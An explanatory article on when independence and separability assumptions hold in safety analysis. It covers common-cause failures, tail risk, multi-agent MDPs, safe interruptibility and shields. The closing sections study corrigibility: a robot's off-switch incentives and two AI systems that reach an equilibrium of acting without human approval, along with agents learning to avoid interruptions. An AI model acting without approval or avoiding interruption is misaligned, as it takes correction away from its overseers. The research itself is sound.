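# Independence and separability assumptions in AI safety, and when they fail

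## What does it mean to treat the parts of a system as independent or separable?

Assuming that the parts of a system are independent or separable lets an analyst study them one at a time and then combine the results. Engineers make such assumptions to estimate the reliability of aircraft, and credit rating agencies have made them to grade bonds. AI safety researchers make them in decision models that give each agent its own problem, in estimates of how often stacked safeguards would all fail, and in safety tests that examine one AI model at a time. These assumptions are sound when the parts barely affect one another and share few causes of failure, but otherwise they can hide the worst outcomes.

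### The basic terms

Two events are independent when learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. Rolling a six on a red die, for example, leaves the chance of a six on a blue die at one in six. If A and B are independent, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), so their separate probabilities are enough to calculate the probability that both happen.

Conditional independence is independence that holds only once some third fact is fixed. A falling barometer and a coming storm go together, but someone who already knows that the air pressure has dropped learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer. *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives numbers for the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's example of a touring theatre company. The leading man and the leading lady usually eat together, and on 10% of nights the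 food is bad. Each falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses are independent once the quality of the food is fixed, both are ill on 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 7.3%, of nights. Multiplying 0.17 by 0.17, which ignores the shared food, gives only 2.9%.

The food can make both actors ill, though neither infects the other. It is a common cause, a single condition that makes several parts fail at once without any of them acting on another. Multiplying the actors' chances of falling ill still gives the right answer within the nights when the food is bad, and within the nights when it is good. It gives the wrong answer when the chances are averages over both kinds of night. Reichenbach's principle was that if two events occur together more often than they would if they were independent, and neither causes the other, then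 a common cause explains the pattern. Philosophers have proposed counterexamples, some of them from quantum physics, but for machines and institutions the principle is at least a good reason to look for a common cause.

A system is separable if we can work out a property of the whole by analysing each part alone and then adding or multiplying the results. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to analysing hazards in engineered systems, gives the example of a complicated object whose weight is the sum of the weights of its pieces. Whether a system is separable depends on the question. We can find the weight of a ship's hull by adding the weights of its steel plates, but we can't find out whether the hull will float by testing each plate alone, because the plates only float once they are joined into a hull.

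Coupling is the degree to which what happens in one part of a system changes what happens in another. In many houses, for example, opening the kitchen tap turns the shower cold. The sociologist Charles Perrow made coupling central to the study of accidents, and called a system tightly coupled when a change in one part can rapidly affect many others. Designers can reduce coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) attributes the safety of air traffic control to deliberate decoupling. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors, limited handoffs between them, and kept enough distance between aircraft that a controller can correct a mistake before it matters.

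### Why analysts take systems apart

The main reason to treat parts as independent is that it leaves far fewer states to consider. Ten parts with ten possible states each have ten billion joint states, but only a hundred states in total when each part is considered separately.

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the social scientist and early AI researcher Herbert Simon (1962) illustrated the point with a safe whose lock has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A thief who tries combinations blindly should expect to go through about half of the 100^10 possibilities, or fifty billion billion. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time, and the expected number of trials falls to 10 × 50, or five hundred. The number falls only because each click gives information about one dial whatever the positions of the other nine. On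 a sound lock, the thief can't test one dial separately from the others, so working dial by dial doesn't help.

Leveson and Thomas list four conditions under which a safety analyst can study a system's parts in isolation and get the right answer for the whole. The parts must operate independently, and each must behave the same when examined alone as it does in the system. There must be no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and the analyst must be able to examine the interactions two at a time and then combine them. They think older electromechanical systems met these conditions closely enough, but that software-heavy systems often do not.

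Checking only pairs of events can miss a dependence among three or more. When two fair coins are tossed, any two of these events are independent: the first coin lands heads, the second lands heads, and the two coins match. But all three occur together with probability 1/4, while multiplying their separate probabilities gives 1/8.

### Simon's near-decomposability

Few real systems meet such conditions exactly, and Simon's main contribution was a theory of the ones that nearly do. In a nearly decomposable system, interactions within each part are strong and fast, while interactions between parts are weak and slow. Simon concluded that in the short run each part behaves almost as though the others were absent, and that in the long run it depends on the others only through their aggregate state.

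His example was a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Well-insulated walls separate the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at almost the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

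A made-up example shows how the two time scales differ. Two rooms have two cubicles each, and each cubicle shares a wall with one cubicle in the other room. Heat flow changes a cubicle's temperature by 1 degree per hour for each degree of difference from its neighbour in the same room, and by 0.01 degrees per hour for each degree of difference across the wall between rooms. The temperature gap inside a room then shrinks very nearly as e^(−2t), with t in hours, and the gap between the two room averages shrinks as e^(−0.02t). Room A's cubicles start at 30 and 20 degrees, and room B's at 18 and 12. An analyst who studies room A alone predicts that it will settle at 25 degrees. After three hours that forecast is wrong by 0.3 degrees. After ten days the room is at about 20 degrees and the forecast is wrong by 5. The wall insulated equally well throughout, but the small flow through it had time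 to add up. Whether room A can be studied alone therefore depends on how long a period the forecast covers.

The mathematics came from a slightly earlier paper, Ando and Simon's *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961), which described a system by a matrix, a table of numbers giving the strength of every interaction. If the entries are close to zero everywhere except in square blocks along the diagonal, one block per part, then one can represent the system as a set of independent subsystems plus a small aggregate system with a single variable for each part. In the building, one thermometer per room is enough after the first few hours. The result gave economists a justification for ignoring weak links when studying one market at a time.

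Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, related the accuracy of treating groups as separate to the maximum degree of coupling between them. The accuracy also depends on roughly how sensitive each group's behaviour is to small changes and how strongly the parts within it are connected, so weak coupling between groups doesn't alone guarantee a good approximation.

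The essay *Simon on complexity* (2013) identifies nonlinearity, meaning effects out of proportion to their causes, as another problem for Simon's view. If a tiny input can tip a part into a different state, a weak link need not have a weak effect. *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems* (Bousquet and Slotine, 2015) partly addresses this problem by extending the analysis to nonlinear systems, with explicit conditions and bounds on the error. It uses contraction theory, the study of systems whose paths converge from different starting points. Many nonlinear systems do not behave like that, so an analyst has to check the conditions case by case.

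Simon acknowledged that near-decomposability is a strong property, one that holds for "vanishingly few systems out of all those that are thinkable", but he thought it was common in nature. He explained why with a story about two watchmakers who each build watches of a thousand parts. One has to start over whenever the telephone rings. The other builds stable subassemblies of ten parts and loses only the one he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added, the first watchmaker takes about four thousand times as long per watch. By this argument, complex things that arise by accumulation tend to consist of stable parts with weaker bonds between them.

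The argument applies less well to things that people connect afterwards. Simon noted that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions at great distances, and he had to make an exception in his account of the economy for consumers, whose spending is strongly tied to almost every industry. He also suggested that complex systems without this structure may largely escape human observation and understanding. If so, the world looks nearly decomposable partly because people mostly notice and understand the parts of it that are.

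### What a separated model can leave out

A model built part by part can omit four kinds of dependence: common causes, failures that spread from one part to another, harms that only joint actions produce, and agents adapting to one another. Distinguishing them helps because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A common cause can make parts fail together even when they don't affect each other. The two actors could have lived in separate towns for the rest of the week and still fallen ill after the same dinner. Thicker walls would help in Simon's building, but keeping the actors apart would not have protected them unless they also ate at different restaurants.

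Barriers help when failures spread. A cascade is a chain of failures in which each one raises the load or risk on the parts still working. Leveson and Thomas describe a related chain involving an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries, whose manufacturer had estimated that a cell would vent once in ten million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for clearing smoke in this event, but the battery fault also shut down the unit that powered it, so the valves could not move. Separate reliability figures for the battery and the smoke system would not have shown that losing the battery meant losing the smoke system.

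A system can cause harm even when none of its parts fails. A rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled them during the crossing, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Each device worked as designed. Leveson and Thomas make the same point about airlines that are free to set their own schedules. One flight landing at Heathrow at 5 pm is harmless, but if every airline chooses 5 pm, the result is chaos. An analyst who adds up the failure rates of the parts will miss this sort of harm even if every rate is correct, because the harm comes from how the parts combine.

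People and other agents that respond to their surroundings raise a different difficulty, because the part under study may change once the others are present. At the University of Graz in Austria, the rudder pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, though the same certified pedals held up in the real aircraft. Testing the pedals alone would not have revealed the cause. The simulator's software left out the slight forward dip that a pilot feels as an aircraft stops, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to.

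Adaptation can also undo a safety measure. Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's argument that backup devices encourage people to take more risks. Leveson argues in *Safety-III* that a long run without losses makes people overconfident, which changes their behaviour and can raise the risk. In both cases, the old failure rate was measured before people changed their behaviour, so it may no longer apply.

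### A worked example: a hundred systems

Suppose each of a hundred systems has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The failures could be independent, or they could all come from a shared shock that has a 1% chance of occurring each year and makes all hundred systems fail at once. Testing any one system would show the same 1% failure rate in both cases.

The expected number of failures is also the same, 100 × 0.01 = 1, because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent. The average is therefore separable in both worlds. But the probability that all hundred fail is 0.01^100 = 10^-200 if the failures are independent, and 1% with the shared shock.

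The shared shock is an extreme case, but even a small shared risk can make joint failure much more likely than it would be if the systems failed independently. Suppose each system still fails with probability 1%, but only a tenth of that comes from a shared shock. The shock then occurs with probability 0.1%, and independent faults account for the rest of each system's risk.

| In a given year | All failures independent | One tenth from a shared shock | All from a shared shock |
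|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of no failures | 37% | 40% | 99% |
| Probability of ten or more failures | about 1 in 13 million | about 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Probability that all hundred fail | 10^-200 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

The middle column is probably the most worrying for anyone who relies on past data. Ten years of records would have only about a 1% chance of including the shock. The other 99% of the time, the records would show scattered single failures, as expected under independence, and contain no sign of the true chance of losing everything.

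Tail risk is the probability of rare, very large losses, as distinct from the average loss. In this example, assuming independence gets the average exactly right and the tail wrong by up to 198 orders of magnitude. That error may not matter much to the owner of a hundred vending machines if each broken machine costs the same to repair. It matters a great deal when losing everything is far worse than a hundred separate losses. Suppose a total failure does a million times as much harm as a single failure, because nothing remains to recover with. Measured in single failures, the expected harm is still about 1 if the failures are independent, but it is 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000, if the shock is fully shared. The independence assumption therefore matters most for catastrophic risk, where the rare joint failure can account for nearly all of the expected harm.

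Credit markets made a version of this mistake before the 2008 financial crisis. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain it with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default. An investor holds a claim that loses money only if both default. If the defaults are uncorrelated, the chance of this is 1%, so the claim is much safer than either bond. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is 10%, and the claim is no safer than either bond. The average loss on the pair is the same in both cases. Rating agencies had built their expertise by judging securities one at a time, which didn't require them to estimate whether defaults would happen together. But the risk of the new products, which were made by pooling loans and selling ranked claims on the pool, depended on how correlated the defaults were.

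By mid-2007 there were 37,000 such issues with the top rating in the United States. That year Moody's downgraded 14% of the claims it had originally rated AAA on one common type, pools of mortgage, credit card and car loan securities. Misjudged correlation was one cause. Another was that small errors in the estimated default rates grew large as banks pooled the claims again. According to a companion paper by Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008), many buyers judged the claims by their expected payoffs, as summarized in a credit rating, and did not consider what state the economy would be in when defaults came. They held what the economists call economic catastrophe bonds, which default only under severe economic conditions, and accepted far lower returns than comparable risks paid elsewhere.

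## When can a problem with several agents be solved one agent at a time?

When several agents share an environment and each chooses what to do at every step, a designer can plan for each one separately and still get the best plan for the group if no agent's choices affect what happens to another and the group's reward is the sum of the agents' individual rewards. A problem too large to solve whole then becomes several smaller ones. Real groups often meet these conditions only approximately, and over a long period even a small departure can lose the group nearly all the reward it could have earned.

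### One decision-maker, then several

A Markov decision process (MDP) models step-by-step choice. *Flexible Decomposition Algorithms for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Problems* (Parr, 2013) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and rewards. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position and whether it is carrying a shelf, the actions moves in four directions, and the reward one point per delivery. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, so the robot doesn't need to remember how it reached its current state.

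A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its value is the total reward it can expect, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts for 37% of the same reward now. The highest value obtainable from each state satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

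The value of a state is the highest achievable sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. A computer can find V by starting with any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge.

In a decentralised MDP, k agents act simultaneously on one process and receive a single shared reward. The state combines their local states, s = (s_1, …, s_k). Each agent sees only part of the state, though their observations together determine all of it. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) gives the example of two rovers on a grid that must meet as soon as possible but can't see each other. Each rover's best policy depends on where the other is likely to be, and therefore on the other's policy.

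### The two conditions and why they work

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, give a formula for each condition. The first is transition independence. For every agent i,

P(s_i′ | s, a, s_−i′) = P_i(s_i′ | s_i, a_i)

where s_−i′ stands for the next states of all the other agents. Once we know agent i's own state and action, nothing about the others changes the odds of where it goes next. The second condition is reward independence:

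R(s, a, s′) = Σ_i R_i(s_i, a_i, s_i′)

Now take a joint policy in which each agent i follows its own rule π_i, based on its own state. Reward independence, and the fact that expected values add, let us split the value of the joint policy into one term per agent:

E[ Σ_t γ^t Σ_i R_i ] = Σ_i E[ Σ_t γ^t R_i ]

Transition independence then makes the term for agent i depend only on π_i, because the other agents' actions don't affect how agent i moves through its states. Each policy appears in only one term, so the designer can maximize the total by maximizing each term separately, which means solving k ordinary MDPs. Letting the agents see one another's states wouldn't help, because those states don't affect an agent's own future states or rewards.

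A problem can meet one condition without meeting the other. The rovers can move without affecting each other, but their reward for meeting doesn't split into one part per rover. When delivery robots get in each other's way, the total reward is the sum of what each robot earns, but what one robot earns depends on where the others drive.

The transition condition is stricter than necessary for this argument. Because it includes s_−i′, it also excludes common causes. If a power cut stops every robot at once, seeing one robot stop is evidence that the others have stopped too. But if each robot's MDP includes the correct chance of a power cut, the expected total reward still splits into k terms, for the same reason that the expected number of failures among a hundred systems was 1 with or without a shared shock. Common causes matter when the reward includes a joint term, such as an extra loss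 if all the robots stop together.

Goldman and Zilberstein add a condition on what the agents observe. To follow a policy based on its own state, an agent must be able to tell what that state is, whatever the others do. In their example of a violation, one of two rovers carries a torch. Switching it on or off changes what the other rover can see, even if it doesn't affect where that rover can go.

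### What separation saves

Rustagi and Saisubramanian run simulations with 25 agents, some of them on grids of 20 by 20 squares. On such a grid, location alone gives the group 400^25, or about 10^65, joint states, while 25 separate MDPs have 10,000 states in total.

Limited information makes the joint problem even harder. In general, an agent in a decentralised MDP may need to base its action on everything it has observed so far, because its whole history can hold clues about the other agents. According to Goldman and Zilberstein, Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best joint policy over a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete. This means no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

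Goldman and Zilberstein then showed how much each assumption helps. If transitions and observations are independent but the reward is still joint, each agent needs only its current local state and the time to choose its actions. The problem becomes NP-complete, which is a large improvement, but no known method solves all such problems quickly. If the reward is also a sum of individual rewards, the agents can solve separate MDPs in polynomial time.

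For example, suppose each agent has two actions and two possible observations, and acts for ten steps. A general policy must specify an action for every possible history, so there are about 10^308 policies per agent. If each agent needs to know only the time and which of two local states it is in, there are about a million (2^20). In a fully separate problem, working backwards from the last step takes forty evaluations per agent, one for each combination of step, state and action.

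A sum of individual rewards is sufficient for separate planning, but it isn't always necessary. If the rovers can meet only at the lander, and every move carries the same penalty, each should take the quickest route there. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that separate planning is optimal here, even though the reward for meeting requires both rovers. With several possible meeting places, the designer can plan separately for each place and pick the best, as long as a rover never gains by switching destinations on the way.

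### Small influences over long periods

In *Scalable Planning in Multi-Agent MDPs*, Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues (2021) show how to measure how far a group is from transition independence. They call a problem δ-transition dependent if changing the other agents' states and actions never shifts the probabilities of an agent's next state by more than δ. The shift is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If a robot's move succeeds 95% of the time in an empty aisle and 94% of the time when others are nearby, δ is 0.01.

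Suppose a designer ignores an influence of this size and gives the robot its own MDP. A standard result, the simulation lemma, limits how wrong the calculated value of any policy can be. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max,

error ≤ γ δ R_max / (1 − γ)²

At each step, the separate model misplaces at most δ of the probability. At worst, this share loses all the reward from the next step on, which is at most γ R_max / (1 − γ), so the loss per step is at most δγ R_max / (1 − γ). Summing over all steps with discounting multiplies this bound by another 1 / (1 − γ).

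With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 × R_max / 0.0001, or 99 R_max. An agent that earned the maximum reward at every step would have a value of 100 R_max, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

Part of the trouble lies in the formula. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof counts a fresh error of δ at every step, until the errors add up to more than all the probability there is. They track how much the two models' predictions still overlap, which is at least (1 − δ)^t after t steps. This gives

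error ≤ R_max / (1 − γ) − R_max / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

or 49.75 R_max in the same case. No one can tighten this further, because Lobel and Parr found a pair of models that reaches the limit. In one model, the agent earns R_max at every step forever. In the other, it has a 1% chance per step of falling into a state that pays nothing. The first is worth 100 R_max and the second 50.25 R_max.

These bounds cover the error in evaluating a single policy. A designer also uses the model to choose between policies, and Lobel and Parr show that the resulting loss is at most twice as large, which here is 99.5 R_max. A made-up example comes close to that limit. Let R_max be 1, and suppose a robot must commit to one of two jobs. In the designer's model, job A pays 0.98 per step but has a 1% chance per step of ending for good. Job B pays nothing at first but has a 1% chance per step of moving to a state that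 pays 1 per step forever. Under the model, A is worth 49.2 and B is worth 49.7, so the designer chooses B. In the real warehouse, the other robots' behaviour removes both 1% chances, so no transition probability in the model was wrong by more than 0.01. Yet job A would have been worth 98, and job B is worth nothing.

The loss is large because the error builds up over time, as the heat did in Simon's building. Over a hundred steps, an event with a 1% chance per step has a 63% chance of happening at least once. The loss depends on how large δ is compared with 1 − γ. The table shows this, with each limit given as a share of the highest possible value.

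| Discount factor γ | Influence δ | Error by the simulation lemma | Error by the tight bound | Loss from choosing by the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 9% | 8.3% | 16.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 9.9% | 9% | 18% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99% | 49.7% | 99.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | over 100% | 90.9% | over 100% |

These are worst cases, and results on many real problems are probably much better. Sahabandu and colleagues tested a method in which each agent in turn finds its best policy while the others keep theirs fixed. On average, it achieved 95% of the best possible reward in a target-tracking problem and 99% in a patrolling problem, and it took 10–20% as long as an exact method. But this comparison was possible only for problems small enough to solve exactly, so it is weak evidence about large groups of agents.

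Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Global Convergence of Independent Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, study agents that learn separately, each treating the others as part of its environment. They define a group's dependence level as its distance, in total variation, from the nearest fully separable MDP. They then bound how far the learned policies fall short of optimal. One part of the bound shrinks with training, while another is proportional to the dependence level and doesn't shrink. For their version of Q-learning with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, that second part is informative only if the dependence level is below about 1 in 80,000.

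A designer can sometimes lower the dependence level by grouping the agents differently. In an example from Jin and colleagues, two of three agents can share information and act as one, and the dependence level is 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875 depending on which two the designer pairs. In simulations, both learning methods they tried did best with the pairing that had the lowest level. A designer who can't treat every agent separately may still be able to treat well-chosen groups separately.

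Parr uses the phrase "weakly coupled MDP" in another sense, for a single MDP whose regions connect through only a few states, as rooms connect through doors. Rooms joined by even a single door can strongly influence each other, because the best route through a room depends on what lies beyond each exit. Parr therefore prepares a set of policies for each room, so that one of them is nearly optimal whatever the values of the exits. Solving a much smaller problem, defined only on the connecting states, then determines which policy to use in each room.

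If each room's stock is good to within ε, by a measure of one-step error, the combined policy is within ε / (1 − γ) of the best. But the stock can be very large. If exit values range from 0 to 100 and ε is 0.01, preparing a policy for every point on a grid of possible exit values would take ten thousand policies for a room with one exit and a hundred million for a room with two. Parr's algorithms reduce this by adding a policy only where the current stock performs worst, though some problems may still need an exponential number of policies.

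### A penalty missing from every robot's model

In Rustagi and Saisubramanian's warehouse example, robots move shelves between locations. One robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor causes no problem, but several doing so at once block human workers. Each robot's movements and delivery rewards are independent of the others', so solving its own MDP gives its best delivery policy. But whether the corridor is blocked depends on the joint state, so none of the separate models includes it.

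Suppose two robots each spend 10% of their time in the corridor with a large shelf, and it takes both robots to block the corridor. As with the two bonds, they are there together 1% of the time if their schedules are unrelated, 10% if they share a schedule, and never if the schedule makes them take turns. Each robot's own record looks the same in all three cases.

Even independent timetables wouldn't keep the corridor clear in a larger fleet. With 25 such robots, at least two would be in the corridor 73% of the time, but a test of any one robot would still find no blockage.

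Rustagi and Saisubramanian address this by dividing the joint penalty among the robots. First, each robot computes its best delivery policy as if it were alone. A central monitor then calculates the penalty these policies would incur together, and a second component assigns each robot a share. A robot gets a larger share if changing its behavior alone, for instance by having it carry a small shelf, would have reduced the penalty more. Finally, each robot recomputes its policy with its share of the penalty included.

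The shares add up to the joint penalty, and each depends only on one robot's local state, so the robots can again plan separately. This loses some precision, because a robot's penalty for taking a large shelf into the corridor no longer depends on whether another robot is there. The robot may therefore avoid an empty corridor.

In a test with two physical robots, the method cut the share of states with side effects from 40% to 10%, on a map where some side effects were unavoidable. When each robot instead treated the other as part of its environment, the share was 47%, slightly worse than with no remedy. In simulation, the basic version of the method took about 12 minutes for 100 warehouse robots but over three hours for 100 agents in a cooking task.

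Rustagi and Saisubramanian's method assumes that side effects are "undesirable but are not catastrophic", which limits its use for safety. It puts finishing deliveries ahead of avoiding side effects, so some blockages can remain even after every robot has updated its policy. The penalty in their experiments also levels off, so an eleventh robot in the corridor adds little to the harm of ten. In a catastrophe, the harm may instead jump when one more agent joins in. The monitor must also be given the joint penalty beforehand, by its designers or through human feedback. People can learn from a few blocked corridors, but after a disaster it may be too late to correct the penalty.

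### Interrupting agents that learn side by side

The robots in these examples follow fixed policies once their designers have computed them. Agents that keep learning can also learn habits from what happens to other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) studies this when people sometimes interrupt an agent to keep it safe. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had earlier defined safe interruptibility for one learner. Roughly, interruptions during training should not change the policy the agent ends up learning, so that it doesn't learn to avoid them.

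El Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes. Bob, in the car behind, never intervenes. Both cars earn rewards for speed, and Adam doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, because the penalty for doing so is smaller than the reward it would lose by being slowed down. Adam can still take control of his own car, but he is now afraid to brake. Giving each car a learning method that is safely interruptible on its own would not prevent this.

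The paper's definition for groups has two parts. First, interruptions must not stop the agents from repeatedly trying every action in every state. Second, what an agent learns from a step must not depend on how often interruptions occur, given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action taken. The paper then compares two kinds of learner. Joint action learners see what every agent did and estimate the value of each combination of actions. Independent learners estimate only the value of their own actions.

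For joint action learners, it is enough that the agents keep exploring and that the learning rule does not depend on interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that these conditions are not enough for independent learners, using a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive a reward of 1 if they match. Interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. Suppose the second agent prefers 1 and, without interruptions, plays 0 only when it explores, which is 10% of the time. The first agent then gets a reward 10% of the time when it plays 0. If interruptions override the second agent on half of all steps, this falls to 5%. The first agent therefore learns a lower value for 0 than it would without interruptions, although the rules of the game haven't changed. A joint action learner avoids this mistake because it keeps separate estimates for the pair (0, 0), which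 always gives a reward of 1, and the pair (0, 1), which never gives one.

The number of estimates a joint action learner needs grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions in every state, while an independent learner needs only five estimates per state. Independent learners need little extra information to satisfy the definition too. They satisfy it if every agent receives a signal at each step that shows whether any agent was interrupted, and discards the steps when one was.

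Discarding data can itself introduce bias. If interruptions occurred only when an agent was about to reach a particular state, the remaining data would make that state look unreachable. The proof avoids this problem because interruptions in its model affect only which actions the agents take, not where a given joint action leads. The proof also assumes that agents store their estimates in tables. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work, and note that a network might fit too closely to the states that interruptions push agents into.

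### Dividing a safety rule among agents

Some designers want a rule that the agents never break, even while learning. A shield is a program that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it is unsafe. A central shield can check the joint action of a group, but this requires instant communication among all the agents. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Melcer, Amato and Tripakis split a central shield into a separate shield for each agent, which removes the need for communication.

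Melcer and colleagues require every combination of individually permitted actions to be safe. Consider two robots at a corridor that has room for one. Each can enter or wait, and the only unsafe joint action is for both to enter, so the robots' shields can't both permit entering. The algorithm starts from one safe joint action, say both waiting, and tries to add individual actions one at a time. It permits the first robot to enter, because the second can only wait. It then does not permit the second robot to enter, because the first might enter too. The first robot now has right of way, but the group has lost the safe joint action in which the second robot enters and the first waits.

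This caution rules out more safe joint actions as the group grows. With 25 robots at the same corridor, 26 joint actions are safe, since either one robot enters or none does. Individual shields can allow only two of them. Where the agents don't compete, however, the shields may not need to forbid anything safe. Melcer and colleagues found that in several test tasks, agents with individual shields never broke the safety rule and performed about as well as agents with a central shield.

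Some rules leave each agent almost no choice once the shield is split. Melcer and colleagues mention a rule that an even number of agents must choose a given action. Whatever joint action the algorithm starts from, changing one agent's choice breaks the rule, so each agent ends up with a single permitted action. The method also requires each agent to observe whatever the rule depends on, such as the robots' relative positions, and to track the shield's internal state without knowing what the others did. It starts from a central shield, which someone must build from a model of how joint actions affect safety, so the agents can act separately only after their designers have analysed them together.

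## Does a safety guarantee for each agent carry over to the group?

Only some guarantees carry over from the members of a group to the group. A property is compositional if a group is certain to have it whenever every member has it. For warehouse robots, staying in the building is compositional, because if no robot ever leaves, the fleet never leaves either. Being light enough for the lift is not compositional, because a lift that can carry each robot alone may still fail when they all board at once.

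A property isn't compositional if even one group lacks it although every member has it. One such counterexample refutes the claim that a group of safe agents is always safe, but it doesn't show how often groups fail. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and the proof would be equally valid whether one pair was unsafe or all 45 were. The counterexample also doesn't rule out that some stricter property carries over. A good counterexample does reveal the mechanism behind the failure, which helps a designer work out which groups to worry about.

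### One agent and an off switch

An agent is corrigible if it prefers to let humans approve, correct or stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) studies when an agent that maximises expected value would have this preference. In the game, a robot can take an action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure how much the action is worth to her. Switching off is worth 0.

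Suppose the robot believes the action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the human knows the true value and decides correctly, waiting for her decision has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, because she stops the action in the bad case. In general, if U is the unknown value, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than E[U] or 0. The robot benefits from keeping its off switch because the human uses information the robot lacks to make her decision.

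This argument holds only if the robot is uncertain and the human is reasonably competent. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, and loses if the human might wrongly stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. An uncertain robot can tolerate many more human mistakes. In the numerical example, if the human decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 7(1 − e) − 6e, which stays above 1 until e reaches about 46%.

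Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive an exact threshold for a model in which the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the robot is corrigible exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

where β measures how erratic the human is. With σ and β both equal to 1, the robot waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Above that range it acts without asking, and below it the robot switches itself off.

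### Two agents that would each wait alone

Agrawal and colleagues then ask whether a group of corrigible agents is corrigible. They count an agent as individually corrigible if it prefers to wait for human approval when all the others are off. An earlier version of *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* illustrates the problem with two countries whose AI systems, A and B, both detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system can act at once, wait for approval or switch off. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

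| | B acts | B waits | B switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| A waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| A switches off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

When B is off, A gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so A is individually corrigible. The game is symmetric, so the same is true of B. When both are on, A's best choice depends on B's. If B waits, A gets 6 by waiting and 4 by acting. If B acts, A gets 2 by waiting and 3 by acting. The game therefore has two pure Nash equilibria, which are pairs of definite choices where neither system could do better by changing only its own choice. In one, both wait and get 6 each. In the other, both act and get 3 each.

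Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible only if waiting together is an equilibrium and no equilibrium contains an agent that would rather not wait. The pair is incorrigible by this definition, even though it also has a better equilibrium in which both wait. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) similarly requires that the only equilibrium be the one in which both agents defer to the human. A strict standard makes sense for a guarantee, because a designer may not know which equilibrium the agents will reach. But "incorrigible" here means only that the agents could end up acting without approval.

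If A thinks B will act with probability p and otherwise wait, waiting is worth 6 − 4p to A and acting is worth 4 − p. Acting is better only if A is pessimistic enough to put p above two thirds. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that developers may build in conservative assumptions about adversaries, which would raise p. The payoffs are invented, so the two-thirds threshold applies only to this example.

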